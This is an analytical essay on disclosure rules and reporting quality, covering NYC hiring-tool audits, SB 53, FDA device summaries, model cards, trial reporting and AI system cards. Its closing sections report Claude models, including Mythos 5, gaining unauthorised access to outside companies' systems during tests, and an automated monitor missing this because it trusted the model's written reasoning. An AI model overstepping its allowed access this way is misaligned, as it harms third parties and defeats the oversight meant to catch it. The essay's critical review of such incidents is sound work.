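New York City has a longer record with mandatory disclosure, having enforced Local Law 144 since 5 July 2023. The law covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity no more than a year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation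 and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices about the tools from 13.

These numbers, bad as they look, don't give a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 were using a tool that the law covers. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer could buy software that ranks every applicant, decide that its recruiters treat the ranking as one factor among several, and publish nothing. It doesn't have to tell anyone about that decision.

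The same 18 reports are consistent with very different rates of compliance:

| Share of the 391 employers the law covers | Number covered | Compliance rate if 18 published |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 391 | 5% |
| 50% | about 196 | 9% |
| 10% | about 39 | 46% |
| 4.6% | 18 | 100% |

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that the absence of a report doesn't show whether an employer broke the law or was exempt. The published audits could also be a biased sample, because an employer whose audit shows a large disparity between groups has a strong reason to ask its lawyers whether the law really covers the tool.

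The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the agency responsible for it. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the right place.

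Complaints are a poor way to enforce a law that requires employers to tell candidates when software assesses them. Candidates are the people most likely to complain, but they often don't know about the software unless the employer tells them. A low number of complaints could therefore mean either that employers obey the law or that candidates don't know it applies.

### Who decides whether a frontier model is covered?

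SB 53 has a milder form of the same problem. If an AI company releases a strong new model without a transparency report, it may have broken the law, or it may have trained the model with just under 10²⁶ operations and owe no report. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how much computing power the company used, and the transparency index found that companies often keep this secret. A private company's revenue may also be unknown, so the public may not be able to tell whether it owes the longer report.

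The problem is smaller for the best-known developers, because their models are so capable and their revenues so large that few people would believe a claim to be exempt. But even they have some discretion over which updates need a new report. A company must publish one when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their own frameworks how they determine when a change is big enough. If a company updates a chatbot ten times and publishes two reports, the other eight updates might be minor, or the company's threshold might be too high.

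The legislature seems to have recognised part of this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, considering whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Ziosi also lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the law for years.

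A simple remedy would be to require companies near the threshold to file a short statement saying whether they are covered and why. A company that filed nothing would then be violating the law, and one that falsely claimed an exemption would have made a false statement that an investigator could test. The EU comes closer to this than California does. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks when its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, even if it wants to argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt from the extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model itself. It still has to find companies that fail to notify it, but a company that does notify it must give its reasons for claiming an exemption.

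### Public summaries of AI medical devices

Outsiders can usually tell which AI medical devices the rules cover, because the FDA authorises them before sale and publishes a list. It also releases a summary for most of them. The manufacturer writes the summary if the device was cleared because it resembles an existing product, which is the usual route. With the list and summaries, researchers can start from a known set of products and measure what is missing.

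Disclosures for AI medical devices leave out a great deal. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the studies, and 82% did not give their ages. A hospital with many elderly patients therefore often couldn't tell from the summary whether the manufacturer had tested the software on elderly people. Only 46% gave detailed results on how well the device performed.

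*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (Mehta et al., 2025) scored 1,012 devices out of 17 for transparency about such things as the training data, the people studied and the accuracy of the results. The average score was 3.3, or about 19%. After the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021, the average rose by only 0.88 points. Other things also changed in that period, so the principles may not have caused the rise.

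Manufacturers may have given the FDA the missing details, since its reviewers see a much longer submission and can ask questions before they authorise the device. A doctor may reasonably trust that review, while a buyer of an unreviewed chatbot has no such review to trust. But the doctor still needs to know whether the device suits a particular group of patients, and can't learn that from the FDA's decision.

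The FDA has tried to fix this with its January 2025 draft guidance on AI device software, which included an example model card that manufacturers could put in their public summaries. Voluntary templates have had only a weak effect on medical authors, so the FDA would probably get fuller summaries if its reviewers requested the missing fields before authorisation, while the manufacturer still needs their approval.

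## Which developers and which fields are most complete, and why?

Popular models and datasets tend to have the most complete cards, and AI companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more than other AI companies. Both patterns could have several causes. There is better evidence that developers disclose more when asked directly, although requests have done little to increase what they disclose about their training data.

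### Why silence should be rare

In theory, sellers should disclose the quality of their products without being asked. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately that a seller with a good product will reveal its quality, and that buyers will then think worse of sellers who reveal nothing. This puts pressure on the next-best seller to disclose, and so on down the line. Economists call this unravelling.

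Suppose ten firms sell models with qualities of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Disclosure is free, and firms can't lie. If a firm discloses its quality, buyers pay that amount. Buyers can't tell the silent firms apart, so they pay each one the average quality of the silent group.

| Firms still silent | What buyers pay a silent firm | Firms that now gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 55 | 60 to 100 |
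| 10 to 50 | 30 | 40 and 50 |
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 and 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | None |

Only the worst firm stays silent, and buyers can work out its quality anyway.

If disclosure costs 12, perhaps for testing or legal advice, the firms at 70 and above disclose first, then those at 50 and 60, then the one at 40. The three remaining firms have an average quality of 20. The firm at 30 would have only 18 left after paying to disclose, so it stays silent, as do the firms at 10 and 20.

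Naive buyers do more damage than the cost of disclosure. If they keep paying 55 to any silent firm, the five firms with quality below 55 stay silent even when disclosure is free. Those firms have an average quality of 30, so buyers overpay by an average of 25.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in a laboratory whether people are suspicious enough of silence. Some participants had private information that they could reveal or withhold, and others had to act without knowing what a silent participant was hiding. The informed participants revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the others were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The informed participants seemed to understand this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on the reaction they expected, and their expectations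 were accurate on average.

Professional buyers may be warier than participants in an experiment. But a hospital that chooses a chatbot every few years gets little feedback that would teach it to be suspicious when a developer leaves information out, and it may never learn what was missing. An article on VoxEU, a website where economists write about their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence can mean.

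AI developers also differ from the firms in the example because they may not know the answer themselves. A developer that never tested its model for bias has no result to reveal. Buyers can't distinguish it from a developer that ran the test and withheld a bad result, so a missing result is weaker evidence of a bad product.

### Popular datasets and models

Developers with a large audience have more to gain from a good card, and their cards are fuller. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 7,433 had a dataset card (the equivalent of a model card for data) with anything written in it. Among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had all five sections that Hugging Face suggests filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

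The gap in useful information may be smaller. The researchers' software looked for exact section titles, so a thorough card with its own headings would fail. But a card could also pass with very little in a section. In the top 100 cards, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up 70%. A third of all the cards had a section on how to use the dataset, which was not part of the template. Authors seem to write more about what helps people use their data than about what might discourage them from using it.

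Popular models show a similar pattern. *Learning From the Best* compared the most-downloaded tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the bottom 80%. The groups overlapped heavily, so if you picked one model at random from each, the popular one would have the longer card only about 65% of the time. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to software and research papers, but they were barely more likely to list datasets or test results in the machine-readable part of the page.

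*AdaQE-CG* (2026), which used a different measure of completeness, also found that popular models and datasets had more complete cards. Datasets labelled by crowds of online workers had less complete cards, probably because nobody was clearly responsible for the documentation.

None of these comparisons can show what causes what. Developers whose models attract many users may get more questions and improve the card in response. A well-funded laboratory may produce both a better model and a better card. Or a good card may attract users. Researchers have directly tested only this last explanation.

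In that test, Liang and colleagues wrote new cards for 42 models, all among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and made the same comparison for 92 similar models without new cards.

| Cards added in the week of | Models | Change in downloads (95% confidence interval) | Change for models without new cards |
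|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
| 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The results suggest a substantial benefit in the second batch and none in the larger first batch. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday, which weakens Liang and colleagues' suggestion that it may have hidden an effect in the first batch. The difference between the batches could easily be due to chance or to the particular models in each. The researchers chose the comparison models at random, but they do not describe randomly choosing which models got a card.

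Even a 29% increase in downloads would explain very little of the gap in completeness. Yang and colleagues found that 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all dataset downloads on Hugging Face, and a good card could not move a rarely downloaded dataset into that group. So most of the association between popularity and completeness must exist because popularity leads to better cards, or because something else, such as money or skill, leads to both.

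### Companies that sell to businesses

Business customers have more reason than consumers to read about a model before choosing it. A company that builds a model into its product takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want assurances about the training data and safety tests. Wan and colleagues give this as one explanation for a large gap in the 2025 transparency index.

The four companies that offered only a programming interface for developers, and sold mainly to businesses, averaged 68 points out of 100. The seven that also offered a mobile app for consumers averaged 30, and the two with only an app averaged 22.5. The gap was widest on the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, where the companies with only a programming interface earned about five times as many points as the others.

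Customers may well have caused some of this gap. IBM, which ranked first, advertises its openness and points out that some other models were trained on pirated data. But the fourth business seller, Amazon, scored only 39, so the gap depends on three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which also differ from the leading developers in other ways.

All four business sellers wrote their own reports for the index, and companies that do so tend to score higher. This can't fully explain the sellers' higher scores, because Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote their own reports and averaged only 36.

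Developers also differ in how much they could lose by disclosing. IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million to build, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million. Details of such modest models are probably worth less to rivals than details of the most advanced ones. Wan and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

The scoring may also have helped companies that sell to businesses, since IBM and Writer could earn points by disclosing that they lacked data on how customers used their models.

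Whether a company publishes its models' weights is a poor predictor of how much else it discloses. The five companies with open-weight models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the other eight, but IBM and AI21 Labs accounted for the whole difference. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 30.

### What happens when somebody asks

Developers may leave information out of a document simply because nobody has asked for it. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to write reports, and 14 agreed. These developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points, although some of the information was too vague to earn a point. During the process, AI21 Labs published the first model card for its Jurassic-2 model.

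The request almost certainly caused much of this disclosure, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the companies would have published anyway. The average also leaves out the five companies that didn't take part. If they published nothing new, the average gain across all the companies asked was about 12 indicators.

Some companies responded much more than others. AI21 Labs gained 50 points over its 2023 score, while OpenAI gained one, even though both companies submitted the same model as the year before. In its only new disclosure, OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated content because the tool was not accurate enough.

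The share of companies that agreed to write a report when the researchers asked also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% (seven of 23) in 2025. Of those that declined, one said that it did not consider itself an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit companies serving businesses, and a third that its team was too busy.

When the researchers sent out draft scores that year, however, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Like the expert's list of missing items in the BMJ Open trial, a draft score shows the author exactly what is missing shortly before a decision that affects them. Companies may find a general invitation easier to ignore than a list of zeros about to become public.

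Customers can also ask developers for information. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Others said they gave customers much more information than they could publish. A large buyer may therefore be able to fill gaps in a model card by asking the developer, but a small business or member of the public has much less leverage.

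### Why some fields stay empty

Developers might leave a field empty because the information is expensive to produce, legally risky or valuable to competitors. The transparency index allows a rough test of these explanations because it counts how many of the 13 companies disclosed each piece of information. The obstacles in the table are partly guesses, since companies rarely give their reasons.

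| Information | Companies that disclosed it | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 | None, and the terms may help in court |
| Results of capability tests | 12 | Little, since good results help to sell the model |
| Supplier of the computing power | 9 | Little |
| Amount of training data | 5 | Secrecy |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 | Cost and legal risk |
| Computing power for the final training run | 2 | Secrecy |
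| Sources of licensed data | 1 | Secrecy and contracts |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | Cost, or an awkward result |

The effort of filling in a field can't explain all the gaps. A company already knows roughly how much data and computing power it used, and could add the figures to a card in minutes. Running new tests takes far more work, so effort probably matters more for evaluation and limitations, two of the sections that developers on Hugging Face most often leave out. Erfan and colleagues found that almost every model there had the basic identifying fields, which take hardly any effort to fill in.

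Legal risk better explains the gaps in disclosure about training data. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions of the index, the average score for computing power rose from 17% to 51%. The score for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%, the only one of the 23 subjects that did not improve. The group of companies changed somewhat between editions, but in response to the same request, companies evidently disclosed much more about computing power than about access to training data.

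Bommasani and colleagues think companies fear liability if their data turns out to contain copyrighted, private or illegal material. That fear is reasonable, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. The German developer Aleph Alpha said publicly that German copyright law required it to delete training data after use, so it could not give anyone access. Publishing risk tests could also help people sue a company if its model later harms them.

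The same concern about lawsuits may explain why developers always fill in some fields. Terms of use state how the developer and its customers divide responsibility, which can help the developer defend itself.

Companies spend heavily on computing power to get ahead of their competitors, which probably explains much of their silence about it. The need for secrecy is less convincing as a general excuse, because eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which have cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

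Some gaps have more ordinary causes. A large company may need its lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree before it releases a fact. Bommasani and colleagues also found that developers often seemed to misunderstand what information an indicator required. Clearer questions could fix the misunderstandings, but would not help if lawyers had advised a company to stay silent.

IBM earned all 34 points for information on the resources used to build its model, so neither the law nor competition makes such disclosure impossible. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends a lot on each company's priorities. They are probably right, but the same disclosure could harm OpenAI more than IBM, because OpenAI's methods are worth more to competitors and its data may carry greater legal risk.

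IBM behaved much like the firm at 100 in the example. If buyers penalised companies for not disclosing, IBM's competitors should have followed, but only Writer and AI21 Labs came close to its score. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little to gain from reaching the top. If so, unravelling has stopped partway, either because disclosure is too costly for them or because customers keep buying without it.

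### Which trial reports are most complete

In medicine, Srinivasan and colleagues matched 1,790 of the trial reports in their sample to the ClinicalTrials.gov registry and found that reports of FDA-regulated trials were slightly less complete than reports of other trials.

| Trials compared | Share of CONSORT items reported |
|---|---|
| FDA-regulated / other | 61.1% / 67.4% |
| With a data-monitoring committee / without | 63.5% / 66.4% |
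| Phase 1 / phase 2 | 59.0% / 66.6% |
| Funded by industry / by US federal agencies | 63.6% / 65.1% |
| North American / European | 63.8% / 67.2% |

The differences in completeness linked to oversight are tiny. The association between FDA regulation and completeness was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. The difference may also be less certain than it looks, because the analysis counted checklist items individually, and items from the same paper tend to be present or missing together.

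FDA regulation probably doesn't cause researchers to write worse articles. Regulated trials may differ from others in phase, field or journal. The gap between medical fields was much larger than any in the table, and Srinivasan and colleagues attribute it to differences in research culture and journal policy. They also suggest that regulators and journals compete for researchers' time. The FDA reviews what a company submits, so the company has good reason to put its effort into the submission and treat the journal article as less urgent.

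The record on legally required results fits this explanation. DeVito and colleagues found that companies were much more likely than universities to post results on the registry on time. Yet industry-funded trials had no clear advantage in journal articles. AI developers may make the same choice under the EU's rules, completing the confidential forms that officials can demand while putting little detail in their public model cards.

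## How can a completed template still mislead?

A researcher or developer can fill in every field of a template and still mislead readers. Sometimes they are gaming the requirement, meeting its form while withholding the information it was meant to reveal. In most documented cases, though, outsiders can't rule out a misunderstanding, an honest mistake or a legitimate reason for secrecy.

### Checklists that don't match the paper

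Some journals publish the authors' completed CONSORT checklist alongside the trial report, so readers can compare them. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, examined 12 randomly selected trials from three journals. Six needed a special version of the checklist, for instance because they randomised whole groups of patients instead of individuals, but none used one, although the special versions had existed for years. For the other six, the researchers compared the checklist with the paper on six core items, and only one paper matched on all of them.

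One mismatch concerned allocation concealment, which stops staff from knowing which treatment comes next. The authors indicated on the checklist that they had reported it. According to their paper, they made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked one "blindly" for each participant. They didn't explain how they kept the result hidden or made sure that they stuck to it, so readers can't rule out that a researcher put back an inconvenient card and drew again. A reader who relied on the checklist would have credited the trial with a safeguard that the paper doesn't describe.

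The authors may well have believed they had answered the question. Blanco and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use "random" loosely, as in a paper where a nurse "randomly opened" an envelope. The item on blinding (whether people knew who got which treatment) begins with "if done", so authors reporting an unblinded trial might skip it. The team compared the original checklist with the final paper, so details may also have been removed during revision.

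Only one of the 12 papers was fully consistent, and with a sample this small, the true share at these journals could be anywhere from under 1% to about 38%. Even 38% would be poor for journals that require the checklist. An editor who sees a completed form may wrongly assume that the paper needs no further check.

### Switched outcomes and flattering conclusions

Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to register its main outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment, so that readers can tell if they later switch it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, under which authors should report every planned outcome and explain any change.

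The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without telling readers that these were new. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that breached CONSORT.

Researchers often have good reasons to change an outcome, so Goldacre and colleagues didn't count declared changes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a larger review, combined data on 6,314 studies and estimated that 29–37% had a discrepancy in a main outcome. However, many of the articles it drew on did not record whether researchers had disclosed the change.

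The direction of the changes is more suspicious than their number. If researchers switched outcomes for reasons unrelated to the results, the switches should make the treatment look better about as often as they make it look worse. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of trials in high-impact journals in which 54 of 82 major discrepancies (66%) favoured statistically significant results. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials, and those trials reported larger effects than the others.

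Switching the definition of an outcome can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight different definitions of bleeding. Depending on the definition, the odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a 77% reduction in the odds of bleeding, to 0.94, a 6% reduction. An author who saw the data and then picked the definition with the largest reduction would have reported a correct figure but misled readers about how much the result depended on that choice.

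Researchers can also report the planned outcome faithfully and then spin it, describing the results so that they look better than they are. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 studies of this practice. Five had measured how often spin appeared in the abstracts of trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and the median rate was 60.5%. Typical examples included emphasizing a secondary outcome that was significant, or treating a failure to find a difference as proof that two treatments work equally well.

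*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts, while *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 35% of 71 trials. Some of the difference may come from the raters, who have to judge what counts as spin. A completeness score would miss nearly all spin, because a paper with spin can still contain every item on the checklist.

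Proving that somebody meant to mislead takes a different kind of evidence. One study in Chiu and colleagues' review used a drug company's internal documents about trials of gabapentin, but researchers rarely have such access. The review found no clear link between spin and industry funding, so a commercial motive can't be assumed.

### The same problems in AI documents

None of the AI cases below includes internal documents showing an intention to mislead, so none is proven to be gaming. But the cases show how much room disclosure documents leave for it.

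A developer can fill a field with text that would fit almost any model. Anthropic described the training data for its June 2026 models as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. It used almost the same words for its September models, so readers can't tell how the data changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is about as general, listing public information, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. These vague descriptions look more like secrecy than attempts to game the template, because Anthropic calls the mix proprietary, the original model card proposal allowed developers to withhold such details, and few readers would mistake these paragraphs for a full account.

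Vague wording does more harm in a promise, as in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that its framework required them only if a model with high cybersecurity risk could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but it relied on indirect tests because it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and saw no ambiguity in the original promise. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, few readers of the framework could have predicted it.

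#### Choosing the test settings

The way a developer scores a test can turn a decline into an improvement. HealthBench, the test of answers to health questions, tends to reward long answers because they have more chances to earn points. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. It deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Its card for GPT-5.6 gives both versions of the score:

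| Model | Average length in characters | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 236 characters under the limit, so the length adjustment added 1.4 points to its score, while it subtracted 1.9 from GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.8 points lower than GPT-5.5 before the adjustment and 0.5 points higher after it.

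OpenAI's reason for the adjustment is sensible, since padding doesn't help patients. OpenAI had also adjusted scores in earlier cards, and it published the unadjusted figures, so the adjustment is similar to a declared change of outcome in a trial. On HealthBench Professional, the version OpenAI recommends for the newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol improved on both measures.

Readers could check this choice only because OpenAI published both scores. AI developers have no equivalent of a trial registry, where they would have to list their tests before running them. A company could run 20 tests, publish the best ten, and fill in the evaluation section truthfully without anyone outside knowing about the other ten. The nearest thing to a registered plan is a company's safety framework, which is why Forlini could report that OpenAI's cards lacked the risk tiers the company had promised in its framework.

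#### Labels and timing

A developer might not publish a new card for a release it treats as a version of a model it has already documented. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Parv complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing safety tests, although the related GPT-5.4 Thinking had a card. Parv guessed that OpenAI had not tested Pro as thoroughly as Thinking.

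Results for a weaker version of a model can't show whether a stronger one has gained a dangerous ability, and readers most need that information about the stronger version. A shared card may still be reasonable if the two versions behave alike. Parv also thought catastrophic risks from GPT-5.4 Pro were highly unlikely, largely because of the safeguards OpenAI applies to models on its own servers.

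Google has used the label "preview" in a similar way. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, records Google's explanation for not yet having published a detailed report on a release. Google said it publishes one such report per model family and would publish the next once the Gemini 2.5 series became generally available. This was already Google's stated policy, but people who use a preview face the same risks as later customers, and Google decides when the preview ends.

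Additions after launch can be useful. On 3 August, almost four weeks after it published the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI added results from an automated system that attacks its models, and dated the addition. This gave readers more information, but too late for anyone who had already decided to use the model.

#### Redaction and length

Redaction can separate a conclusion from its evidence. Anthropic's September card refers readers to an August risk report for the reasoning behind its higher estimate of alignment risk, but the public copy is redacted. Companies have good reasons to hide some details, such as how to get around a safeguard. An outsider can't tell whether a passage was removed for that reason or because it was embarrassing, but an auditor with the full text could.

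Important findings are easy to miss in a long document. Anthropic's June card runs to more than 316 pages, although its two-page summary does mention that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. OpenAI opens its GPT-5.6 card with the six most important things to know, which helps. But someone who skims the first sentence of each point would learn a lot about OpenAI's safeguards and miss one of the main warnings. The first point begins by saying that the models are better at cybersecurity but don't reach the highest risk level. It adds only at the end that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely.

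OpenAI may simply have grouped its results badly. Listing the worst result separately would leave less room for doubt.

### Checking a system card against later evidence

Claude Mythos 5 is the best available test case for accuracy, because Anthropic published a detailed card for it in June 2026 and reported much more about it in September.

In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5 had behaved about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in its alignment tests, and better than most earlier Claude models. Over the following months, it discovered four incidents in which Claude models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

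In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was more severe than anything it had reported in its system cards, and that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this serious. When it then recreated parts of the incidents as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

| Question | June card | September assessment |
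|---|---|---|
| Does the model act recklessly? | Sometimes, to achieve a user's goals | Yes, and more severely than the cards had reported |
| How does it compare with other Claude models? | Roughly level with Opus 4.8 | The worst of those tested on the behaviours seen in the incidents |
| Did the tests cover this situation? | The card included many tests of reckless and destructive behaviour | No earlier test had combined mixed signs of reality with a task that had no permitted solution |

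The June card identified the right kind of problem but made it seem milder than it was. The two comparisons used different tests, so the later one doesn't prove that the earlier scores were wrong. There is also no sign that Anthropic knew about the Mythos 5 incident when it published the card. The company seems to have fallen short in what it tested and noticed rather than in how honestly it filled in the card.

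The error mattered little to some readers, such as a business using Fable 5 to draft emails. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A regulator relying on the card to judge how well Anthropic understood its most capable model would have had more reason to feel misled.

Later reports can be wrong too. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and thought the models had believed their targets were simulated. By September, it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

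A reader who compared only Anthropic's June and September summaries could conclude that the company's overall judgement hadn't changed. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in September, but it had already called alignment risk "low" in the June summary, perhaps loosely.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside evaluator, also reported on Mythos 5. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safety filters. Anthropic's June card already included results from AISI, so outside testing before release had not revealed everything either.

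Other gaps between cards and later evidence are smaller or harder to judge. Anthropic corrected its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it, removing a quotation that had come from a different model. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic also reported a training error that had affected that model and two earlier ones, which already had cards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the error in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* but praised the company for disclosing it.

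In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast how often the model would produce forbidden content in real use. These forecasts could have been a useful test of OpenAI's accuracy, but by the time it published the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed its method so much that it couldn't fairly compare them with what had happened. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future. When it tried the new method on GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 might correspond to about 8 or 12 in reality. If OpenAI keeps the method stable, readers will be able to check at least one part of its next card.

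These cases come disproportionately from companies that publish a lot. Anthropic looks worse here than a developer that never reported an incident or wrote a card detailed enough for anyone to contradict. That is a poor reason to trust the developer that disclosed less.

### Does scoring completeness reward the wrong thing?

A completeness score counts every completed field, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose one developer fills in 18 of a template's 20 fields but gets six wrong, while another fills in 14, all correctly. The first developer gets the higher score despite giving fewer correct answers.

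| Measure | Developer with 18 answers | Developer with 14 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 90% | 70% |
| Fields that are both complete and correct | 60% | 70% |

Ranking the two by completeness would put the less reliable document first. It would also encourage the more careful developer to fill its six empty fields with vague text, since empty fields score nothing.

Scores can also reward effort and length, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge of the transparency index. They also found that companies publish a wide range of tests but often describe the methods in too little detail for outsiders to make much use of the tests. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded how many pages each company's card devoted to safety, including 16 pages on severe risks in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini. Page counts are easy to compare, but a company could raise its count by adding charts.

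A completeness score would not have exposed the problem with the Mythos 5 card, because no template has a field for a situation that nobody has thought to test. Completeness is still worth measuring, since nobody can check a claim that a developer never makes, but a high score is not evidence of accuracy. Reviewers could make completed templates less misleading by requiring answers that someone could prove wrong, such as a figure with its test settings, and by giving credit to developers who admit they did not test something.

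### What outside checks add and cost

An outside checker doesn't need to verify every field. If somebody picked three of the first developer's 18 answers at random, the chance that all three were correct would be

12/18 × 11/17 × 10/16 ≈ 0.27,

so the checker would find at least one error about 73% of the time. With five answers, the chance rises to 91%. A developer that doesn't know which answers the checker will choose has a reason to get all of them right. The calculation assumes that the checker can recognise a wrong answer, which is the expensive part.

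In medicine, Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial, or 67 to 469 hours for 67 trials, even though they used mostly public documents and looked only at outcomes. They know of only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they recorded.

Finding an error did not mean that anyone corrected it. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 misreported trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. Giving peer reviewers the means to check doesn't seem to help either. The 2023 review of discrepancies mentions a trial in which sending reviewers information about each study's registration had no effect on the number of discrepancies.

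Checking an AI company takes much more access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

Preparing for an outside investigation has already led Anthropic to look in a place it had missed and find another incident. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. Anthropic discovered the fourth, which dated from January, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

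Few outsiders could search that much material without the company's help, and software cannot fully replace people. When Anthropic tested one type of automated monitor on the incidents, it missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning.

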